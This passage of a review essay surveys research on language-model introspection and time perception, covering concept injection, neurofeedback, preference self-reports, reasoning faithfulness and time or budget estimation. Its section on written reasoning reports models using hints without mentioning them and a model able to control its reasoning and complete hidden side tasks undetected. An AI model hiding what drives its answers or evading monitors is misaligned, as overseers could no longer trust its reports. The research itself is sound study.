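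Singh and colleagues hold that introspection requires more than privileged access. They compare it to reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. The rule would often be right, and the activations would cause its reports, but it would not represent anything about the state it was reacting to. They accept that Binder's models may have had privileged access, but by the same standard they do not consider self-simulation enough for introspection, because a program that runs itself to compute its output is doing its ordinary work without forming a description of it.

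The gaslight trials do not show that the models lack such descriptions, because a system could represent the content of its own state without knowing where that content came from, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The trials count most strongly against the specific claim "someone has altered my activations". The weaker report "something is unusual" could be true in both kinds of trial, and the model's state could have caused that report.

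*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced a path by which models detect injected concepts. The injected concept activates certain features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The path is absent in the base model and appears to form when developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards "yes", but the path still only detects anomalies, which is all that Singh and colleagues grant.

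A model that merely tends to say yes also could not say where a change took place. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to pick the position. They found that components in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, while components in a later layer helped it select the position. Intervening on the middle-layer components could stop the model from reporting a position even when the later components had the right information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) argues that such tests measure something more specific than yes-or-no questions do. These tests still do not require the model to know what the injected concept is.

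### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, people see a score computed from their brain activity and try to raise it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in 2025. In one experiment, they labelled sentences based on a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

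Singh and colleagues found that the model could have solved the original task just by understanding the sentences. In one version of the task, a simple classifier given only Llama-3.1-8B's initial representations of the words predicted the labels at least as well as the full model did. In another version, the labels had followed the moral content of the sentences. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations instead, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

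Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. However, a model can raise a score for moral content by writing a sentence about helping people, which requires no access to its internal state. To rule this out, Aoki and colleagues had the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, it received a score from 0 to 100 that depended on its activations, for example on how positive they were. Nobody told it what the score measured. Positive activations raised the score in one group of sessions and lowered it in a second, while scores in a third group were random. A model that could control its activations should have ended up with more positive ones in the first group than in the second.

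The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B, making 120 comparisons across layers and datasets. They measured both the activations and the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 45 comparisons, but all the effects were small, and more than half of the 45 came from a single sentiment dataset. In the sentiment sessions they charted, positivity rose over the turns in all three groups, even when the scores were random, so a rising score alone would not have been evidence of control.

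Forty-five is more than expected by chance, because Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The feedback probably had some effect, but the models could not use it reliably. The test is also demanding, since a model might be able to monitor a state it cannot change.

### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues asked whether one can tell from a model's internals if a self-report is grounded. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had hidden weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as noise and price. The weights were random, so the model could not infer them from common sense, and the training examples never stated them. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

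A model can act on a preference that it cannot yet describe. Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its weights.

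Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of what the model had learned, layer by layer, and found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. They suggested that the parts of the network that produce verbal reports can use only information available early enough. A further experiment supported this. The smaller Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

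The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned to choose well for the same new character, but only one could report the preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers measured how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. They could do this without reading any of the reports. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that the accurate reports came partly from the same stored information as the choices.

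The method works for groups of models but not reliably for individual ones, because the scores overlap. Some accurate reporters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for unrelated reasons. Their models were reporting preferences stored during training, and reporting a thought that lasts only for one conversation may require something else.

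### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is partly the reasoning itself, because the model uses the steps it has already written to produce the next. It is also a self-report, since readers take it to show why the model reached its answer. The report can be inaccurate even if every step is valid, because activations not reflected in the text may also have influenced the answer.

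To test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In published tests, models have often used the hint without mentioning it. The reader then sees a complete argument for the answer and no sign that the hint influenced it.

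Lindsey notes that models sometimes misdescribe how they calculate. In one case, a model's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the one, but its circuits had used a different method. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, so the model could have learned the explanation from its training text without any access to its own circuits. The sum was correct, so checking it would not have exposed the false explanation.

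A model might also deliberately shape its written reasoning. Aoki and colleagues cite a finding by Yueh-Han and colleagues that models had less control over their written reasoning than over their final answers. This would make the reasoning harder to fake, but the difference may be shrinking in newer models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as among the most capable it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

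## Whether language models know how long they have been reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can reread it, but the text does not record how long the writing took. People now give language models tasks that last from minutes to days, often with a deadline or a limit on cost. To manage such tasks, a model has to estimate how long it has been working and how much longer it will need.

### What could serve as a clock

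Language models have no built-in clock. But a model processes each token together with information about its place in the sequence, so its activations can reflect roughly how much it has written. The software around the model can also attach a timestamp to each message, offer a tool that reads the computer's clock, or count the tokens used so far and add the total to the model's input.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, gave a rule for turning a token count into time:

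elapsed seconds = number of tokens × seconds per token

The rule works while the model is writing, if the model writes at a constant speed and knows that speed. It does not help with the time between messages, because the model does no computation then. A user may paste a long document in a second or spend ten minutes typing one line, and the model receives only the text.

### Why tokens do not fix seconds

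A model usually does not know how fast it generates text. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives an example in which the same 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through a network service, or 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Because the text is identical each time, the model cannot work out its speed from what it has written. Some companies also offer the same model at different speeds.

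Like the step count in step logic, a token count does not give the time in seconds, partly because tools add time without adding many tokens. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent's total time as the time it spends generating text plus the time its tools take. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) reports that tools took between 54% and 73% of the wall-clock time, depending on the model. At those shares, an agent that spends 60 seconds generating text would take between 130 and 222 seconds in total.

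How long each move takes affects which strategy is best. Ma and colleagues had models of several sizes play text-adventure games under a time limit. In one game with no added delay, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion because it could make more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, the larger model won every game because its moves were better. A model that cannot tell how long its moves take has no basis for choosing between many quick moves and a few careful ones.

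### Estimates before and after a task

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from writing a "hello world" program to summarising documents and building a search tool for text patterns, and most took between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation between estimates and actual times |
|---|---|---|
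| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated by 4 to 7 times, which is how Garikaparthi summarised the results overall. But the median estimates of the two open models, Qwen3 and OLMo3, were too low, and neither model's correlation was statistically different from zero.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have learned from text how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed. GPT-5's median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 7.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.78 at the highest, largely because the work took longer. The evidence from Qwen3 is less clear. With its reasoning mode on, it wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its median ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi concluded that its estimates did not account for the extra reasoning. But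 if the estimates had stayed the same, the ratio should have fallen to about 0.2, so they probably accounted for some of it.

The models' estimates were no more reliable after they had finished a task. On average, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3 came close, estimating 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but Garikaparthi considered this a coincidence because its estimates did not rise and fall with the actual times.

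A model might still know which of two tasks will take longer. With randomly chosen pairs, the models were nearly always right, since one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then chose 26 hard pairs:

- 5 pairs had durations within 5% of each other.
- 10 pairs matched different kinds of task with similar durations.
- 11 pairs were counter-intuitive, because the task with the harder label finished sooner. Programming a type of memory cache (hard) took 9.4 seconds, for example, and solving a logic puzzle (medium) took 10.1.

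Overall accuracy on these pairs was between 46% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 got 2 of the 11 counter-intuitive pairs right (18%), which Garikaparthi took as evidence that it judges duration by difficulty. This evidence is weak. A model that guessed would do that badly about 3% of the time, and if four models guessed, at least one would do so about 12% of the time. Some of the pairs also differed by only a tenth of a second. The random pairs show that models can rank tasks when the differences are large.

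Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six longer tasks that required tools, such as building a web page and debugging a project. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, but had estimated that they would take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o completed only two. Four of its runs lasted about ten minutes each, and it later estimated that two of these had taken about 30 seconds each.

### Forecasts and recall in October 2026

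Newer models are better at forecasting their own running time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, with each model working as an agent in its developer's own software. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high.

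These forecasts rose almost in proportion to the actual times. When one task took ten times as long as another, the forecast was typically 8 to 13 times as long. Most of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, so a user with records of past runs could correct much of it by dividing the forecast by three. In a preliminary study, Sol and the earlier Fable 5 also gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled human than for themselves, so they were not simply repeating human durations.

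Ofengenden and Andriushchenko then asked the models how long 23 finished runs had taken. When Sol could see the full record of a run, its typical error was 7%. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, along with the model's hidden reasoning, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6. For Sol and Astra, most of the error came from short science questions. On the other tasks, all three models were off by a factor of 2 or less.

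Many of the models had searched the record for clock readings. An outside observer could have done the same, so their accuracy did not require privileged access. Removing the hidden reasoning also removed information about how much the model had written, though, which complicates the comparison.

### Judging time with and without cues

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues reported more favourable results on a different question. They showed models two finished replies of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. When they provided no timestamps, they told the models that both replies came from the same system running at constant speed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six models:

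| Information provided | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.8 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
| Token counts | 92.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Timestamps that agree with length | 80.9 | 96.6 | 99.3 |
| Timestamps that contradict length | 26.8 | 82.5 | 99.2 |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 12.9 | 48.8 | 99.1 |

In the last two rows, the shorter reply had taken longer according to its timestamps, and the researchers counted that reply as the right answer. The models without special training in reasoning still often chose the longer reply, and token counts made this worse. QwQ, a reasoning model, almost always followed the timestamps.

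Wang and colleagues concluded that language models can perceive the passage of time to some extent, but their test supports a narrower claim. When text is generated at a constant speed, a model only has to recognise which of two texts already in its context is longer. It does not need to know how many seconds either took to generate, or to notice time passing while it writes.

Their other experiments have similar limits. When users said they were in a hurry, most models wrote shorter answers, by up to 21% on one set of questions, with little loss of accuracy. But a model could do this just by treating a request for speed as a request for brevity. In a bomb-disposal game, every 500 tokens of reasoning used up 5 seconds of a countdown that the models could see. QwQ wrote less at each move as time ran out, while Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed. The game fixed the number of seconds per token, but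 on real computers that number varies.

### Noticing that information is old

Even with a timestamp on every message, a model may ignore the time that has passed. An agent that looked up a share price an hour ago should check it again before answering a new question about it, but it doesn't need to look up the Earth's radius twice. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (October 2025) tested such decisions. They wrote 1,864 conversations, varied the gap before the last question (short, medium or long), and asked people whether the agent should use its tool again. They kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed.

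Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, where guessing scores 50%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models used their tools more often when they had timestamps, whether or not people thought a new search was necessary. They also used them more often in longer conversations, so they may have treated the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time. Giving the models the elapsed time directly made little difference, which shows that subtracting timestamps was not the main difficulty.

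Part of the problem may be that models rarely mention time when they reason. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time. A general reminder that time had passed had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. The open models that the researchers trained on the human judgments improved greatly.

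### How far through its reasoning a model is

A model's activations can contain information that the model never reports. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the activations of three small open models show how far along their reasoning is. They collected the models' reasoning on about 25,000 mathematics problems and divided each text into ten equal parts. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict which part a token came from using the activations at that token.

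The best probes were right 30% to 36% of the time on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, compared with 10% for guessing, and their wrong answers were usually close to the correct part. On longer texts, which the probes had not seen in training, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%.

The probes may rely partly on token position. If a model usually writes 16,000 tokens, a probe can predict that token 8,000 is halfway without any information about the state of the problem. In a text of 24,000 tokens, that prediction would be wrong, because token 8,000 is only a third of the way through. This would help explain the lower accuracy on long texts.

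### Why the information may not reach the report

Researchers train a probe with the right answers, such as "this token is from the seventh part", which a model does not get in ordinary training. For the model to output "I am 65% finished", its later layers would have to turn the activations the probe reads into those words, and learning to predict human text does little to teach this. A report of elapsed seconds would also require the model's current speed, which its activations need not contain. Concept-injection experiments found a related gap, in which a model's middle layers registered a change but its answer was that there had been none.

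Training can partly close the gap. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues inserted correct progress percentages into reasoning texts and trained the three models to write the percentages themselves. The best model, a version of Qwen3-4B, was off by an average of 16 percentage points on mathematics problems. The best versions of the other two were off by 28 and 29 points.

Rules that divide the current token position by a typical length often did better than the trained models on problems outside mathematics. On Qwen3-4B's longest mathematics texts, however, the best rule was off by an average of 37 points and the trained model by 19, so the model had probably learned more than its position.

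Some error is unavoidable, because a model that continues twice from the same point may finish at different lengths. To measure this, the researchers had each original model continue eight times from each of 3,000 points. For Qwen3-4B, the true percentage varied by an average of 2.7 points, much less than the trained model's error of 16.

An error of 16 percentage points in a model's reported progress can matter to someone who is waiting. Suppose a model has worked for 30 seconds at a steady speed and is halfway through, so it needs another 30. The user will expect to wait about 15 more seconds if it reports 66%, and about 58 if it reports 34%.

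### Supplying a clock

The simplest remedy is to tell the model the time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest was told the deadline only at the start, it reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When each message also showed the seconds remaining, it reached a deal in 32%. It was able to negotiate, since it reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was on the number of messages instead of the time.

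The model could have worked out most of the elapsed time without a clock. The simulation charged each message at 150 words per minute and told both negotiators this, so 150 words always used up one minute. In May 2026, the researchers tested what would happen if they instructed models to track the time themselves. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | Deadline given once | Told to track time | Shown time remaining |
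|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it tracked the time itself than when it saw a countdown, while GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it tracked the time than when it had no help. In another test, a reminder to act with urgency, which contained no times, led GPT-5.1-chat-latest to make more deals than the countdown did. A model can therefore miss a deadline because it does not change its behaviour, even when it has enough information about time. In the original experiment, a countdown produced a statistically clear improvement in only five of the ten model configurations.

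A clock helps less reliably when the model must choose to read it. In January 2026, Ma and colleagues gave models a timer tool and three-quarters of the time they normally needed. In two of the three tests, GPT-5.1 used a tool on only 8% of questions, and it finished 48% and 34% of all questions on time.

### Supplying a token budget

Software can report token use exactly, so a model with a visible token budget doesn't need to know how fast it generates tokens. But agents may not adapt to a budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.8 searches when it could use 30 tool calls and 14.2 when it could use 100. Making agents aware of their budget improved their results.

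A model that knows how much of its budget it has used may still not know how much more it needs. In *BAGEN* (June 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. For each turn of a completed run, they told the model how much it had used up to that point and asked for lower and upper limits on how much more it would need. The model could also say that it would not finish within the budget.

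All five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them, on all four kinds of task. On software repairs, the actual amount fell within the model's predicted range at most 44% of the time. In runs that were going to fail, the models usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth. Stopping a run when the model reported that the task was impossible still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, and reduced the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

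For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicting the remaining work was harder to learn than predicting success. Training raised its accuracy in predicting whether it would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training, the actual remaining work fell within its predicted range only 47% of the time.

### Training with timing signals

Some researchers train models to keep to a budget. *Engagement Process* (May 2026) pairs budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens with instructions in ordinary language. The smallest budget goes with a request for an immediate answer. This can teach a model how much to write when someone is in a hurry, but an answer of the same length will take longer on a slower machine.

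Ma and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that depended on time. The model got no reward for a late answer, and a larger reward for a correct answer that used more of the available time. They also scaled the generation times it received to imitate faster and slower machines. A model trained this way cannot rely on one fixed speed and has to use the times it receives.

When given three-quarters of the usual time, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model used the timer on every question. It finished on time for 53% of problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B. On a set of science questions, the figures were 52% and 36%. It still missed the deadline on nearly half the questions, so reading a clock does not ensure that a model finishes on time.

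### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked their three models, all of which could read a clock, to work on each task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours.

| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error factor | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
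| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It adapted better on open-ended work, such as improving a program for a problem with no perfect solution. The gap between the models remained when the researchers ran Fable in OpenAI's software and Astra in Anthropic's, so the software was not the main cause. The researchers suggested that training on instructions about duration might produce this kind of control, but did not test this.

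Fable often did much of its thinking before it read the clock. In one run, the researchers asked it to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before it first read the clock, counted its time from that reading, and answered 15 minutes into the run. Software could give a language model something like McCarthy's clock interrupt by pausing it at set intervals and adding the time to its input.

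Astra kept time much better, but it did not always use the time for work. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the model issued a sleep command after it had apparently finished in 14, and rechecked earlier work in 74, which may or may not have been useful. Across the whole test, Astra ran about 12 times longer on the longest requests than on the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks.
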